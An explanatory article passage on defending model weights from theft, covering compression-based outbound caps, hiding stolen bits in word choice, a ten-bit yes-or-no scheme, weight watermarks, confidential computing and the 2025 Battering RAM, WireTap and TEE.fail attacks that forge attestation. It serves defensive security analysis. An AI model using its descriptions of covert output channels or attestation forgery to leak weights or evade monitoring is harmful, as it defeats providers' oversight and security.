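### Text compresses too

Defenders can use compression as well. Language models predict text well, and predictable text takes fewer bits to store. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-weight model to compress chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of the size of the plain token numbers. Versions of the model adapted to particular topics reduced this to about 10 per cent.

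A server inside the data centre could compress each answer this way, and a machine outside the cap could restore it. The provider with a cap of 20 gigabytes a day could then lower it to 2. A thief who uses the spare half of the cap would then need 1,000 days to send a terabyte instead of 100. Compressing the weights 16-fold would reduce the 1,000 days to about 62.

The lower cap doesn't slow a thief who hides data in the choice of words, because restoring the text brings back the same words, including the hidden bits. The theft would still take 12.5 days. A provider therefore needs both caps, to limit a thief who takes over spare bandwidth, and recomputing, to limit one who alters honest answers.

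Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues propose a more radical method that limits both kinds of thief. A small model outside the protected zone writes an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, and a large model inside the zone replies to them. Only ten bits leave the protected zone for each answer, whatever an intruder does to the large model. By comparison, a 300-token answer could carry up to about 24 hidden bits under the recomputing check.

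The yes-or-no exchange has worked poorly so far. The researchers used Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one, and looked at problems that Opus solved and Haiku didn't. Ten replies from Opus let Haiku correct 23 to 72 per cent of its mistakes on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Much of the benefit came from having Haiku check its own work. On a set of school maths problems, it corrected 23 per cent with replies from Opus and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions. Opus could also see the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in normal use. The tests covered only maths, science and code, and a yes-or-no exchange would probably be less useful for a letter to a policyholder.

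### Marking weights and changing them

A watermark in the weights can help a provider find out where a theft happened. It is a pattern of tiny changes that identifies a particular copy. Brown and colleagues hid 128 bits in one layer, enough to record the time and the data centre. Calculating the changes took a tenth of a second, so each data centre could have its own watermark and renew it often.

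The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. A thief who repaired a compressed copy would train it on about 800 times as many tokens, and Brown and colleagues didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The provider also needs access to the stolen weights to read the mark, and it won't have that if the thief runs the model privately. A watermark helps investigators after a copy turns up, but it doesn't slow the leak.

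Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Another scheme they studied regularly rotates some weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days won't fit together. A thief can undo the rotation in a single layer fairly easily, but rebuilding a whole model this way proved much harder.

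### Memory that the machine's owner can't read

Confidential computing, which NEAR AI used, is meant to keep the weights unreadable even to someone who has hijacked the server, whereas caps and recomputing are meant to limit what leaves it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of memory that the processor encrypts and decrypts only for that program. Recent processors from Intel and AMD offer this, as do Nvidia's graphics processors for data centres.

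Encryption isn't enough by itself, because a thief could run altered software inside the protected memory. Attestation is a way for a machine to prove what software it has loaded. It could protect weights like this:

1. The provider stores the weights in encrypted form.
2. When a server starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key built into the chip.
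3. The provider's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, it sends the key for the weights into the protected memory.

An administrator who copies the server's encrypted memory can't read the weights, and neither can a cloud company that rents out the machine. This matters to a developer whose models run in other companies' data centres. Attestation can also protect the checking server. Rinberg and colleagues note that this server could run in a trusted execution environment even if that made it slow, because no customer is waiting for it.

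The fingerprint shows which program started, but not whether that program has flaws. After a break-in like the one at NEAR AI, where the intruder's code ran inside the protected memory, the processor would still report the expected fingerprint. Recomputing and caps on outbound traffic therefore remain useful.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 showed that someone who can open the server can defeat these protections cheaply by putting a small circuit board between the processor and its memory chips.

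Battering RAM, by a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium, used a board that cost about $50. The board behaved normally while the server started and then redirected the processor to other parts of memory, which let the researchers read or replace protected data on Intel and AMD machines. WireTap and TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere, recorded encrypted data as it passed between the processor and memory. Because the processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, the researchers were able to work out the secret keys used to sign attestation reports by comparing the recordings. WireTap worked on older memory, while TEE.fail worked on newer DDR5 memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

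With such a key, an attacker can present an ordinary computer as a protected one. TEE.fail also used forged reports to make Nvidia's protection appear active when it wasn't. A thief could use such reports to get a key server to release the decryption key for the weights. The signing key could even come from a machine the thief bought legally, so the key server should also check that the chip belongs to the provider.

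Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a locked data centre with trustworthy staff. But insiders and states are the attackers most likely to get a circuit board into a rack, and Anthropic's controls are also weakest against them.

### Private prompts and filters that read them

Trusted execution can protect customers' prompts as well as model weights. The insurer's application would check the server's attestation, then encrypt the policyholder's letter so that the approved program could read it but the provider's staff could not.

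Encrypting prompts so that the provider can't read them conflicts with many of the provider's other defences. The provider needs readable prompts to filter them at the gateway, to recompute answers, and to compare many requests from one account for signs of a slow attack. Protecting only the weights avoids this conflict, because the gateway can still read the text.

The provider can move the filter and the checking server into their own protected environments and let customers verify those too. But each update to a filter changes its fingerprint. If customers have to approve every new version, a fix for a new jailbreak may take days to reach them. Customers who let the provider approve versions instead have to trust it not to approve one that copies their prompts.

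The filter could send out only an account number and a verdict, like the narrow signal in OpenAI's zero-retention design. Staff could still count alarms by account, but they couldn't read the flagged prompts to find out which alarms were false.
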